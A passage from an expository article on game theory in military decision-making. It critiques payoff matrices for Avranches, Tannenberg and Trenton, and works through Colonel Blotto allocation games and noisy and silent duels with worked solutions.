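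In Haywood's account, both generals made the cautious choice, but Hitler then overruled Kluge and ordered him to attack. This moved the result from Bradley's third-best outcome to his best. German losses were catastrophic, and Kluge killed himself soon afterwards. Still, the actual result was less favourable to Bradley than the one in the matrix. Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019) notes that the Allies never completely encircled the Germans at Falaise, and blames tense command decisions, German desperation and poor coordination in the field.

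The table does not show that Hitler's order was irrational and Kluge's preference rational. The attack was a gamble on Bradley's choice. If Bradley had sent his troops east, the attack would have cut the gap, which is the best German outcome of the six. Its failure doesn't show whether it was a bad gamble. Kluge may also never have had a free choice between the two columns, because Hitler had demanded an armoured thrust towards Avranches on 2 August, and by 6 August Kluge was committed to launching one that night.

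### Intelligence disclosed later

Haywood's tables assume that each commander chose without knowing the other's choice. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, re-examined Haywood's paper, by then among the most cited in military operations research, because facts revealed long after its publication were relevant to both the history and the core of its argument. Koudela accepts that sources opened decades later show Haywood's details of the commanders' decisions to be inaccurate. The main secret of this kind was Allied codebreaking, which governments kept from the public until the 1970s.

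Station HYPO dates the codebreakers' warning of the Bismarck Sea convoy to 19 February 1943, well before the convoy sailed. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) says that radio intercepts gave the Americans the convoy's origin, destination and date, but not its route. According to a Royal Australian Air Force account, planners also accurately deduced the likely route from various data.

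Kenney should still have searched north. Because the table has a saddle point, that was his best choice whether he solved the table or read the convoy's orders. But this makes the battle weaker evidence that he planned against the enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions. If p is the probability that the convoy sails north, searching south gives an average of 3 − 2p days of bombing, which is less than the two days from searching north whenever p is above one half. A commander who relied entirely on intentions, and thought the northern route slightly more likely, would have made the same decision.

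Intelligence matters far more at Avranches, where Bradley's best choice depends on Kluge's. If Bradley knew the attack was coming, his best response would be to hold his troops, and he would not need caution or maximin. Military History Now reports that Hitler sent his order by radio, where the Allies could intercept it, because he distrusted the landlines after the attempt on his life on 20 July. But it also quotes Lyman Kirkpatrick, an intelligence officer with Bradley's army group, who thought that 70% of the best information came from combat intelligence sources such as aerial scouts, the Resistance and prisoners.

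If any of these sources showed Bradley what Kluge was doing before Bradley had to choose, Haywood's table is the wrong model, because it assumes simultaneous choices. Bradley could then hold if Kluge attacked and go east if he withdrew. Kluge's better option would be to withdraw under strong pressure, which is one rank worse for him than the cautious result in the simultaneous game.

### What a historical match can prove

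Kenney's decision is consistent with maximin, dominance, a best response to intercepted orders, and a guess that the convoy was more likely to go north, so it is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Cases where these rules lead to different choices, as they can at Avranches, are more informative, but the historian has to know what the commander knew and when.

The analyst also fills in the cells after learning how the battle ended. In *The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level*, another monograph from the School of Advanced Military Studies, Lunde (2020) repeats the social scientist Brian Martin's warning that users of game theory can adjust the values until they get the result they want. Lunde's example shows how easily a doubtful value can enter the matrix. In January 1777 the British general Charles Cornwallis, with about 8,000 regulars, faced George Washington's 1,400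 regulars and 3,400 militia across a creek at Trenton. Washington could retreat, defend, or slip away in the night and attack Princeton, behind the British. Cornwallis could attack that night or wait until morning.

Lunde ranks the six outcomes for each general and finds that attacking Princeton dominates Washington's other plans. Cornwallis's best response is to attack at night. Cornwallis instead waited, and Washington left a small rearguard and attacked Princeton successfully. Lunde concludes that game theory could have shown Cornwallis a better plan. However, the analysis depends on the ranking of one outcome, in which the British attack at night while Washington is marching. Lunde first describes this as a probable defeat for Washington, but then ranks it as his second-best outcome. If Washington's staff had ranked it last, attacking Princeton would no longer have dominated the other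 plans.

How analysts treat mismatches is also a problem. When Kenney's choice agrees with the solution, this seems to support the theory, but when Cornwallis's choice disagrees, the analyst concludes that Cornwallis made a mistake. If both results count in the theory's favour, no battle can count against it. Analysts can also explain a mismatch by arguing that a commander misunderstood the game. *The Battle of Austerlitz and the Utility of Game Theory* (Lehmann, 2024) explains the Allied attack on Napoleon's right flank in 1805 as the best strategy in the false game that Napoleon had led the Allies to see. This reading is plausible, but an analyst who may also choose what each side believed can make almost any decision look rational. Lehmann acknowledges critics such as the philosopher Jon Elster, who rejects rational-choice explanations of historical events for their empirical failings.

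A fairer test would have staffs write down their tables and predictions before an exercise or operation, then compare the predictions with those of simpler rules across many cases. Haywood's two battles work better as illustrations than as tests. Lunde cites Clausewitz for a similar point, that a historical example can explain an idea without proving it. The Bismarck Sea shows particularly well that a sound decision can end in disaster, which is worth teaching to officers who will later review other people's decisions.

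### Cantwell's Tannenberg matrix

Haywood recognised that staffs would need a way to score the outcomes of a battle. Cantwell proposes one and applies it to the Tannenberg campaign of August 1914, in which a German army in East Prussia faced two Russian armies with the Masurian Lakes between them. The Russians had the larger force. He takes the courses of action from a Marine Corps training scenario loosely modelled on the campaign. The Germans have four and the Russians six, which gives 24 pairings. His procedure has ten steps:

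1. Choose the friendly course of action most likely to bring a decisive victory.
2. Rank all the friendly courses by the best effects they could have.
3. For each friendly course, rank the enemy's courses from best to worst for the friendly side.
4. Mark every pairing as a win, a draw or a loss.
5. Give the best pairing the highest score, which is the number of cells, here 24.
6. Number the other wins downwards from there.
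7. Give the worst pairing a score of 1.
8. Number the other losses upwards from there.
9. Rank the draws in the numbers that remain.
10. Copy the scores into an ordinary payoff table.

The table below shows the results for the German side, with W for a win, D for a draw and L for a loss. Fixing an enemy force means keeping it occupied so that it cannot help elsewhere.

| German plan | Russians attack north alone | Russians attack south alone | Russians attack both at once | Russians attack north, fix south | Russians attack south, fix north | Russians defend in depth |
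|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack north, fix south | 24 W | 23 W | 22 W | 3 L | 15 D | 2 L |
| Attack south, fix north | 16 W | 17 W | 11 L | 7 L | 8 L | 1 L |
| Defend in place | 13 D | 12 D | 6 L | 5 L | 4 L | 14 D |
| Defend on the Vistula | 21 W | 20 W | 19 W | 10 L | 9 L | 18 W |

Dominance eliminates most of the payoff matrix. Whatever the Russians do, the Germans score higher by defending on the Vistula, a river to the west, than by attacking south or defending in place, so they can drop those two plans. The Russians want low scores, and attacking north while fixing the south gives a lower score than any of their first three courses against every German plan, so they can drop those three. This leaves the Germans with two plans and the Russians with three.

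Without randomising, the Germans can guarantee 9 and the Russians can hold them to 10, so there is no saddle point. The Russians also have no use for a defence in depth, which would do badly against a German army that is usually on the Vistula. This leaves four cells:

| | Russians attack north, fix south | Russians attack south, fix north |
|---|---|---|
| Germans attack north | 3 | 15 |
| Germans defend on the Vistula | 10 | 9 |

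If the Germans attack north with probability p, the two Russian courses give them the same average when

3p + 10(1 − p) = 15p + 9(1 − p), which gives p = 1/13, or about 7.7%.

The Germans defend on the Vistula 92.3% of the time, while the Russians attack north 46.2% of the time and south 53.8%. The value of the game is about 9.46. Cantwell gets the same figures by running the full table through GAMS, a modelling program.

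He runs the full table because political pressure made a withdrawal to the Vistula extremely undesirable for the Germans, and his scores count only the physical effects on the opposing force. But adding back plans that are worse in every column cannot change the solution. He would have had to lower the scores in the Vistula row to account for politics.

In the real campaign, the Germans attacked in the south, a plan that dominance rules out, and destroyed a Russian army there. Cantwell notes that some historians credit this success to the Russians' failure to press their advantage in the north. His table is consistent with that reading, since the German attack scores 17, a win, if the Russians attack only in the south. A defence on the Vistula scores higher still, at 20. Anyone who values destroying an army above a successful stand behind a river has reason to question that ranking.

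According to the letters in the table, every German plan loses if the Russians attack north and fix the south. The Russians could therefore guarantee a German defeat, and the mixture would be pointless if the German commander cared only about winning, drawing or losing. In the mixed solution, the Germans draw about 4% of the time, when they attack north and the Russians attack south, and lose otherwise. The value of 9.46 is thus an average over mostly lost battles. The probabilities of 7.7% and 92.3% depend mainly on how much worse one defeat is than another, which ranks cannot measure.

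### Why ranks cannot set the odds

Cantwell's scores are ordinal, so he calculates his mixture by averaging ranks. The one-rank gap between 9 and 10 could represent a few hundred casualties or the loss of a province. An ordinal scale such as superior, excellent, good and fair is enough to identify dominance and saddle points, because these only require comparing one outcome with another. Cantwell cites Haywood's 1950 paper for the view that such a scale is enough to find the best strategy, but this is false when the best strategy is a mixture, because the mixture depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes.

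Suppose the Germans would regard the outcome ranked 10 as almost as good as a draw, and the outcome ranked 9 as nearly as bad as the one ranked 3. The staff could then replace 10 with 14 and 9 with 4. To keep the order, it could place the outcomes ranked 4 to 8 between 3 and 4, and those ranked 11 to 14 between 14 and 15. No pairing has changed its rank, so the same plans dominate the same rivals. The equation becomes

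3p + 14(1 − p) = 15p + 4(1 − p), which gives p = 10/22, or about 45%.

The share of attacks has risen almost sixfold. If the second scale is right, using Cantwell's mixture would also reduce the average the Germans can guarantee from 9 to about 4.8. Williams found that small random errors in a table usually do little harm, but treating ranks as measurements is a different kind of error and could be much larger.

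The German share is the difference between the two Vistula outcomes divided by the sum of that difference and the difference between the two outcomes of attacking north. This is 1/(1 + 12) on Cantwell's scores and 10/(10 + 12) on the altered scores. Both Vistula outcomes rank between the two outcomes of attacking north, so the Vistula difference is always the smaller one and the share must be below one half. The table uses four scales that all keep Cantwell's order.

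| Values given to ranks 3, 9, 10 and 15 | Germans attack north | Russians attack north |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 10, 15 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| 3, 4, 14, 15 | 45.5% | 50% |
| 3, 9, 10, 30 | 3.6% | 75% |
| −20, 9, 10, 15 | 2.8% | 16.7% |

So the ranks support some advice. The Germans should defend on the Vistula more often than not, and should never attack south or defend in place. As Cantwell suggests, they would also gain by persuading the Russians that an attack in the north was coming. The Russians' best response to such an attack is to defend in depth, and the Germans would then win by defending on the Vistula. However, the ranks are almost useless for forecasting the Russian plan.

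Cantwell's method for valuing intelligence has a related fault. He measures the worth of information as the difference between 18, the German score on the Vistula if the Russians defend, and 9, the score if they attack south. But a German commander who learns that the Russians will defend stays on the Vistula anyway, so the information gains him nothing. Information is useful only when it changes his decision. Here, that happens when he learns that the Russians will attack south and changes his plan, raising his score from 9 to 15. Even that gain of six is a difference in ranks, so he cannot compare it with the cost of an air patrol.

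### Better numbers or a smaller claim

One remedy is to obtain cardinal payoffs from the commander using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The staff gives the outcome ranked 3 a value of 0 and the outcome ranked 15 a value of 1. It then asks the commander to imagine choosing between the outcome ranked 10 for certain and a gamble between the other two. The value of rank 10 is the probability of the better outcome at which the commander would be equally willing to accept the gamble or the certain outcome. The staff finds the value of rank 9 in the same way.

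If the answers are 0.7 and 0.5, the German share of attacks is 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. The two questions add little work for a staff that has already ranked 24 outcomes, but few commanders could answer them precisely. If each answer could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the difference between them could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and the share anywhere from 0 to about 29%. The answers also describe only German values. The German guarantee holds even if the Russians value the outcomes differently, but any prediction of what the Russians will do requires them to share the German values.

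To allow for this imprecision, the staff can run a sensitivity analysis, solving the game under many plausible scales and reporting the conclusions that hold in all of them. The table of four scales is a start. The staff should vary the ranks as well as the gaps between them, because a change in rank order may remove dominance even though a change in the gaps cannot. For example, if the staff swaps ranks 8 and 9, defending on the Vistula no longer dominates attacking south, because it is now slightly worse when the Russians attack south and fix the north. The share of attacks in the north rises to about 14%, but the attack in the south still gets no share in the solution, and a commander can rely on that result much more than on the 14% figure.

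A staff can also use the matrix only to organise its discussion, a more modest use that Cantwell supports alongside his calculations. He observes that most staffs find it difficult to agree on the effects of each encounter, and he values the procedure because it makes them consider what the enemy could do to every plan. Two officers who disagree about the Vistula may find that they disagree about one cell, which they can investigate. He also concedes that few battles repeat under the same conditions, and suggests that mixed strategies suit recurring operations such as convoys and flights. Haywood likewise thought that mixed strategies were harder to apply but might be useful to small units.

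This use risks leaving the numbers in the briefing after the discussion has ended. Cantwell quotes a passage in the Army's own manual on staff operations about staffs too often presenting "subjective conclusions" as "objective results of quantifiable analysis". A mixed strategy calculated to three decimal places from ranked guesses is a clear example. A staff that wants only the discussion should probably stop after checking for dominance and a saddle point.

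### Payoff matrices at the operational level

Lunde largely accepts this limit. He writes about the operational level of war, where commanders plan campaigns that link individual battles to national strategy. He names three obstacles that have kept game theory out of such planning: the complexity of the environment, the way the actors keep responding to one another, and mathematics that most Army staff officers do not know. Critics also object that training officers and reducing a campaign to a small game take time.

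Lunde uses ranked outcomes and looks for dominated strategies and Nash equilibria. He deliberately avoids games that end in a mixed strategy, because solving them depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. This approach is consistent, but a staff that followed it could not solve the two-base problem, Avranches or Tannenberg, since none of them has a saddle point. Surprise and secrecy also matter most in situations of this kind.

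Lunde has the staff work through the same problem with different orders of moves, to account for actors who respond to one another. In his exercise, a corps staff considers whether the United States should send more forces to a friendly country near a powerful adversary. Each side can build up its forces or refrain. If both build up, war follows, which both rank as the worst outcome. The United States' first choice is that neither side builds up, its second is to build up alone, and its third is for the adversary to build up alone. The adversary's first choice is to build up alone, and its second is that neither side builds up.

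| Adversary's rank, U.S. rank (4 is best) | U.S. builds up | U.S. refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary builds up | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Adversary refrains | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, refraining from a build-up is the dominant strategy for the United States, and the adversary builds up alone. If the United States moves first and the adversary sees the move, the adversary builds up only when the United States refrains, so the United States does better to build up. The analysis needs only each side's ranking of the outcomes, because it doesn't average payoffs, and a staff can explain it to a commander on a single page.

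The matrix's simplicity makes it less realistic, which is Lunde's first obstacle. Two options per side leave out how many troops to send, how quickly, and what the host country's population will tolerate, though Lunde's scenario says that the population does not want occupation by either power. The result also depends heavily on ranking war as the worst outcome for both sides. If the adversary would rather fight than watch the United States build up alone, it will build up whatever the United States does, and moving first no longer helps. Before the staff could use the table to decide whether to send the troops, it would need intelligence on the adversary's order of preference, which is hard to get.

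## Dividing forces among several fronts

Lunde's two-by-two table leaves out how many troops to send, which is the only decision in the Colonel Blotto game. Two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's allocation. Whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it and its value, so the game is zero-sum.

The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. In his example, as Shubik and Weber describe it in *Systems Defense Games*, a defender holds three points against an aggressor of equal strength. The colonel comes from a puzzle by Hubert Phillips, who wrote as Caliban. Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses, and he does not know how the three enemy units holding them are arranged. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, trace the name to Phillips's problem book of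 1933, while Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, dates the colonel's first appearance to 1924.

### Four regiments against three

A smaller version of the puzzle has only two posts but keeps the same forces, four regiments for Blotto and three for the enemy. The side with more regiments at a post scores one point plus one for each enemy regiment there, and a tie scores nothing. If Blotto sends all four regiments to the first post and the enemy splits its three as (2,1), Blotto scores 3 at the first post and loses 1 at the second, for a net score of 2.

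| Blotto's score | Enemy (3,0) | Enemy (2,1) | Enemy (1,2) | Enemy (0,3) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blotto (4,0) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blotto (3,1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Blotto (2,2) | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Blotto (1,3) | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Blotto (0,4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Highest | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | |

There is no saddle point. With a fixed split Blotto can guarantee only 0, and the enemy can hold him only to 3. Blotto's best mixture is (4,0) and (0,4) with probability 4/9 each and (2,2) with probability 1/9. Against each enemy split it averages:

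- (3,0): (4/9 × 4) + (4/9 × 0) − (1/9 × 2) = 14/9
- (2,1): (4/9 × 2) + (4/9 × 1) + (1/9 × 2) = 14/9
- (1,2): (4/9 × 1) + (4/9 × 2) + (1/9 × 2) = 14/9
- (0,3): (4/9 × 0) + (4/9 × 4) − (1/9 × 2) = 14/9

The enemy can hold Blotto to the same figure by playing (2,1) and (1,2) with probability 4/9 each, and (3,0) and (0,3) with probability 1/18 each. Blotto then averages 14/9 from (4,0), (2,2) or (0,4), and only 12/9 from (3,1) or (1,3). The two guarantees match, so the value of the game is 14/9, or about 1.56.

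Most of Blotto's gain comes from hiding which post he has chosen. If he tossed a coin between (4,0) and (0,4), he would still guarantee an average of 1.5. If he always sent everything to the first post, the enemy could tie by putting all three regiments at the second.

### Solutions for equal and unequal forces

Larger games need other methods. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, credits Borel and Jean Ville with solving the case of three equal battlefields and equal forces in 1938. Gross and Wagner (1950), in the RAND memorandum *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, let the commanders divide their forces as finely as they liked. They solved this version for two battlefields with forces of any size, and for any number of equally valuable battlefields with equal forces.

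Suppose Blotto has 10 battalions, the enemy has 8, and there are two equal hills. To win both, Blotto must send more battalions than the enemy to each, and he has only two to spare. One of Gross and Wagner's solutions has him choose among (1,9), (3,7), (5,5), (7,3) and (9,1) with equal probability. If the enemy plays (4,4), only (5,5) wins both hills, and the others win one and lose one. If ties count as half a win, Blotto wins the same number of hills on average against every other enemy split. So a 25% advantage in numbers gives him a 20% chance of taking both hills. With 9 battalions against 8, the chance falls to one in nine.

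Gross and Wagner solved the case of three hills and equal forces geometrically. Blotto draws a triangle whose sides are proportional to the values of the hills, inscribes a circle in it and builds a hemisphere on the circle. He picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface, projects it straight down onto the triangle and joins it to the three corners. This forms three smaller triangles, one on each side, and each hill receives a share of his force proportional to the area of the triangle on its side. If one hill is worth at least as much as the other two together, no such triangle exists, and both players should send their entire force to that hill.

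For three equal hills and 12 battalions a side, this method sends each hill between 0 and 8 battalions, with every amount in that range equally likely. An enemy that sends y battalions to a hill, up to 8, therefore wins it with probability y/8. The enemy wins an average of one and a half hills with (4,4,4), (6,6,0) or (8,4,0), so it gains nothing by choosing one of these splits over another. If it sends all 12 to one hill, it wins only that hill. By contrast, a commander who predictably sends four battalions to each hill loses two hills to (6,6,0). Three separate draws between 0 and 8 would work as well against the enemy as this method, but they would seldom add up to 12. The hemisphere links the draws so that they always do.

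Roberson's *The Colonel Blotto game* (2006) completed the solution for unequal forces on three or more equal battlefields. His 2010 *Errata* corrects a detail in the case where one side is much weaker. The table applies his results to ten fronts when the stronger side has 100 brigades.

| Weaker side's brigades | Chance it leaves a given front empty | Fronts it wins on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 5 |
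| 50 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 80% | 1 |
| 15 | 80% | 0.67 |

With 50 brigades, the weaker side abandons half the fronts on average and sends between 0 and 20 brigades to each of the others. The stronger side sends between 0 and 20 to every front, so where both sides fight, their forces are equal on average. The weaker side wins an average of 2.5 of the ten fronts this way, and it would do equally well against this opponent by sending five brigades to every front. But if the stronger side expected an even spread, it could send ten brigades to each front and win them all. The weaker side removes this risk by abandoning some fronts at random.

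A side with 15 brigades can choose two fronts at random and divide its force between them at a random point. With n fronts, W brigades for the weaker side and S for the stronger, Roberson gives the weaker side's average share of the fronts in this range as

2/n − 2S/(n²W).

Here the difference is 0.2 − 0.133 = 0.067, or two thirds of one front. With fewer than ten brigades, the weaker side wins nothing, because the stronger side can put ten on every front.

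The number of fronts also matters. If there were only five, the stronger side could put 20 brigades on each, and a force of 15 could not win any of them. With twenty fronts, the same 15 brigades would win one and a half on average, or 7.5% of the total. A weaker side therefore has reason to open new fronts, as long as the enemy values them.

### Better odds and linked fronts

All this advice depends on the larger force winning for certain. Shubik and Weber doubt that it does, because the sizes of the winning and losing forces in major battles do not seem to bear out Napoleon's dictum that God is on the side of the strongest battalion. They use a formula in which numbers only improve the odds. At a target that favours neither side, a force of x beats a force of y with probability

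xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ).

The exponent m measures how much the relative size of the forces matters. A force twice as large as its opponent wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 80% if m is 2 and 97% if m is 5. As m grows, the model approaches the ordinary Blotto game.

When m is small enough and the targets are independent, Shubik and Weber find that both sides should divide their forces in proportion to the targets' values, without randomising. Suppose two fronts are worth 10 and 6, Blue has 16 units and Red has 8. Blue sends 10 and 6, and Red sends 5 and 3. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the forces there, so Red wins each front a third of the time and gains an average value of 5.33. If Red sent all eight units to the first front, it would win there 44% of the time and gain an average of only 4.44. Blue could publish its plan without losing anything, because Red's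 proportional split is already its best response.

If m is 5, the proportional split leaves Red with an average of about 0.5, but Red can raise this to about 2.5 by attacking the first front with its whole force. Blue then has a reason to move troops there, and secrecy matters again. Planners therefore need to estimate m before choosing between a steady, proportional defence and a concealed, uneven one. Shubik and Weber call the form of this relationship an empirical question that depends on the target, doctrine, morale and many other factors.

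The advice changes again if the fronts depend on one another. Suppose the ten fronts are links in a supply line that fails if any one falls, and 15 Red brigades attack 100 Blue ones. Red can send all 15 to one link chosen at random. Blue can put 15 brigades on at most six links, so Red cuts the line at least 40% of the time, even if a tie counts as a successful defence. In the ordinary game, the same Red force wins under 7% of the fronts. If the fronts are instead ten relay stations, any one of which can carry all the traffic, Blue can put 15 brigades at one station and ignore the other nine.

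One target can also protect another without having any value of its own. In Grometstein and Shoham's game, an attacker fires missiles at a base, and a radar guides the base's interceptors. The attacker may first fire some missiles at the radar. If those missiles outnumber the interceptors defending the radar, they destroy it, and every remaining missile reaches the base. Otherwise, each interceptor at the base stops one missile. The attacker scores one point for each missile that hits the base and nothing for destroying the radar.

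With three missiles against three interceptors, a defender who valued the radar at zero would keep all three interceptors at the base. The attacker could then destroy the radar with one missile and score 2 points with the other two. In the solution, the attacker fires two missiles at the radar half the time, one a sixth of the time and none a third of the time. The defender assigns one interceptor to the radar half the time, two a sixth of the time and none a third of the time. The attacker averages 5/6 of a point. In very large games with equal stockpiles, the defender commits about 37% of its interceptors to the radar, and about 37% of all the attacker's missiles reach the base.

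### Dividing aircraft over a campaign

In the Blotto game, a commander divides his force once, but an air commander can divide the same aircraft differently on each day of a campaign. Dresher's *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign* (1954) models a campaign in which aircraft attack either the enemy's air force or surface targets, and the best tactics depend on the rate of losses. Berkovitz and Dresher (1959) add air defence as a third task. Their next version, *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* (1960), distinguishes bombers, which can attack the enemy's air force or support ground troops, from fighters, which can defend against air attack or support ground troops.

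In the last strikes of the 1960 model, both sides devote every aircraft to ground support, because destroying enemy aircraft only helps in later strikes. Suppose an aircraft supporting ground troops earns one point per strike, and one attacking the enemy's air force destroys half an enemy aircraft on average. If every surviving enemy aircraft would otherwise support ground troops, the attack gives up one point now and saves half a point in each later strike. It therefore loses half a point if one strike remains, breaks even with two, and gains 1.5 points with five. Air defence also becomes pointless near the end, because no enemy bombers are attacking the air force. This rough calculation leaves out losses to air defence and the attacks that a destroyed bomber would have made, which the full game must include.

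A staff could use this result to question a plan that keeps attacking airfields to the last day. But both sides in the model know when the campaign will end. If a ceasefire might come at any time, a commander who delays ground support until the final strikes may never provide it. The staff must then weight each later strike by the chance that it will happen, which makes early ground support more attractive.

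### What computers can solve

A commander can divide 100 brigades among ten fronts in about 4.3 trillion ways, far too many for an ordinary payoff table. But the average result depends only on how often each front receives each number of brigades, and there are just 1,010 of these frequencies. Dziubiński credits Ahmadinejad and colleagues with the first efficient method for units that cannot be split, in 2019, and Behnezhad and colleagues with a linear program small enough for practical use.

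Explicit formulas do not yet cover every case in which forces must be assigned as whole units. Dziubiński adds solutions for many cases with equally valuable fronts. The largest remaining gap involves a side that is much weaker than its opponent but still has a chance. If the stronger side has 100 brigades and there are ten fronts, the gap covers weaker sides with 11 to 17 brigades. A planner with 15 brigades therefore has no general formula, but can still get a numerical answer from a linear program.

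Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give an algorithm that solves the game with divisible forces to any desired accuracy. It works for any two budgets and any front values, as long as both sides agree on what each front is worth. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the game and the accuracy required. They can also compute an exact solution quickly if no front's share of the total value exceeds half the ratio of the weaker force to the stronger.

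They also warn against solving such a game by rounding forces to fixed steps. Rounding creates ties, which an opponent can win by sending slightly more than the rounded amount. In one of their two-battlefield examples, a player can gain a twelfth of the total value this way, however small the steps. An analyst should therefore use whole units if the brigades are indivisible, but not as a shortcut for divisible resources such as flying hours or ammunition.

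These methods need two sides with opposed interests. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) proves that when the two sides' payoffs are not exactly opposed, the problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general, even with only two battlefields. No efficient method is known for that general problem. The same is true of a contest among five players who value the battlefields differently and share tied ones equally. Planners for a coalition war therefore can't assume that a solver for the two-sided game will work for theirs.

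### Movement, reserves and observation

Even in an exact solution, each commander gives one order and then waits. If Blotto sends (4,0) against (2,1) in the small example, he beats two regiments at the first post and loses the second to a single regiment. A real commander would march on to the second post, where he would outnumber the enemy again. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues) lets the two sides make further choices on each battlefield once their troops arrive, but that does not by itself allow troops to move between battlefields.

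The standard game also gives commanders no reason to keep a reserve, because any force a player does not allocate is lost (Roberson and Kvasov, 2012). Their paper, *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game*, studies a version in which unused forces keep some value, which suits a commander who may need the troops next month. But a reserve can also be valuable in the same battle, because the commander can wait to see where it is needed.

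In the small example, suppose Blotto tosses a coin to decide which post gets three regiments, and holds the fourth in reserve until he sees how the enemy has divided its force. If the enemy has played (2,1) and Blotto's three regiments are at the first post, he sends the reserve to the second, ties there and scores 3 overall. If his three are at the second post, he sends the reserve there too and scores 1. He averages 2 against every enemy split, compared with 14/9 when he commits all four regiments at once.

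Blotto could guarantee 3 if he saw the enemy's split before committing any regiments, but only 0 if the enemy saw his first. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024) study the cases in between, where one side's scouts have some chance of discovering the other's allocation. Players in their model need to stay within budget only on average, which simplifies the mathematics. They use the model to compare the effects of better information and greater strength. A commander with four regiments against three would need to make that comparison when deciding whether to buy reconnaissance or a fifth regiment.

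## When to fire, where to search and how to pursue

In Blotto games, commanders decide only how to divide their forces. Once two forces meet, each side must also decide when to shoot, where to look for a hidden enemy, and which way to turn. Analysts usually treat these decisions as zero-sum games, because one side's hit or escape is the other's loss. Mesic and Hamilton (2004), in *A Simple Game-Theoretic Approach to Suppression of Enemy Defenses*, use two-player games to study attacks on air defences and other targets whose crews can react.

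### A duel in which both sides hear the shots

Blue and Red walk towards each other with one bullet each. Both have the same chance of a hit, which rises from 0 at the start to 1 at point-blank range. If we measure time by accuracy, a shot at time t hits with probability t. Blue scores 1 if it hits Red first, −1 if Red hits it first, and 0 if both survive. Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, trace the first extensive work on such games of timing to RAND between 1948 and 1952.

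In the noisy duel, each side hears the other's shot. If Blue fires at t and misses, Red knows that Blue has no bullet left and walks on until it cannot miss. Blue therefore averages t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1 if it fires first at t. If Red fires first at t, Blue averages 1 − 2t for the same reason. Waiting improves Blue's own shot but lowers its average if Red shoots first. The two averages are equal at t = 1/2, so each side should fire when its accuracy reaches one half.

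If Red fires earlier, say at 0.4, Blue averages 0.2. If Red waits longer, Blue has already fired and averages 0. Red can guarantee 0 in the same way, so this is a saddle point.

When the two sides differ in accuracy, both should fire once their accuracies add up to 1. If Blue's accuracy is t and Red's is only t², this happens at about t = 0.618, and Blue averages 0.236. If Blue wrongly believes that Red shoots as well as it does, it fires at 0.5 and, if Red waits, averages 0. The opposite mistake lowers Blue's average by the same amount. If Blue waits until 0.618 when Red's accuracy is really t, Red fires just before then and Blue averages −0.236 instead of 0.

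### Why silence calls for a random firing time

In the silent duel, neither side can hear a miss, so there is no penalty for shooting slightly too early. The opponent will still fire at its planned time instead of waiting for a certain hit. If Blue always fires at 1/2, Red can fire just before and hit half the time. When Red misses, Blue hits half the time, so Blue averages −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. Blue's best fixed time is about 0.41, but if Red knows that time, it can still average 0.17.

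Blue therefore needs to draw its firing time at random. Let f(t) be the density of that draw, which gives the relative likelihood of each firing time. Let m be the probability that Blue's shot would hit if Red never fired, and H(s) the part of that probability that comes from shots before time s. If Red fires at s, Blue wins with probability H(s) + (1 − s)(m − H(s)), and Red wins with probability s(1 − H(s)). The duel is symmetric, so its value is 0, and Blue looks for a draw that makes these two probabilities equal at every time Red might sensibly choose. That requires

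H(s) = (1 + m)/2 − m/(2s).

The rest follows in three steps:

- By s = 1 Blue has certainly fired, so H(1) must equal m. The formula gives H(1) = 1/2, so m = 1/2.
- Blue starts firing where H(s) = 0, which is at s = 1/3.
- H(s) rises at the rate s × f(s), and the formula gives that rate as 1/(4s²). So f(s) = 1/(4s³) between 1/3 and 1.

Blue never fires when its accuracy is below one third, and 62.5% of the time it fires before its accuracy reaches one half. If Red fires at a time s before 1/3, Blue's average payoff is (1 − 3s)/2, which is positive.

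Alpern and Howard credit this density to Samuel Karlin's 1959 textbook and extend the result to contests in which several marksmen shoot at targets and the longest successful shot wins. Two marksmen never fire below an accuracy of 33% if they share the prize after a double miss, or below 41% if a double miss counts as a defeat for both. Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, traces the general solution to a paper by Rodrigo Restrepo, after finding that textbooks covered only duels with one or two bullets or left out the proof.

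The advice also changes if the duel starts at close range. If two aircraft come out of cloud when each already has an accuracy of 0.4, each should fire at once 62.5% of the time and otherwise wait until its accuracy is at least 0.5. If they meet at an accuracy above 0.5, both should fire immediately.

All these results require knowing both sides' accuracy curves in advance. If Red fires at time s with a true accuracy of r, Blue's randomly drawn firing time gives Blue an average payoff of (1 − r/s)/2. If Red is 20% more accurate than Blue believed, Blue's average payoff falls from 0 to −0.1. With missiles, the accuracy curve also depends on the opponent's actions. *PoKER* (2026), a study of air-to-air missiles, distinguishes the maximum range against a passive target from the shorter ranges at which a missile can still hit a target that manoeuvres. A pilot can lower the attacker's accuracy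 by turning away, an option these duel models do not include.

### Searching two channels

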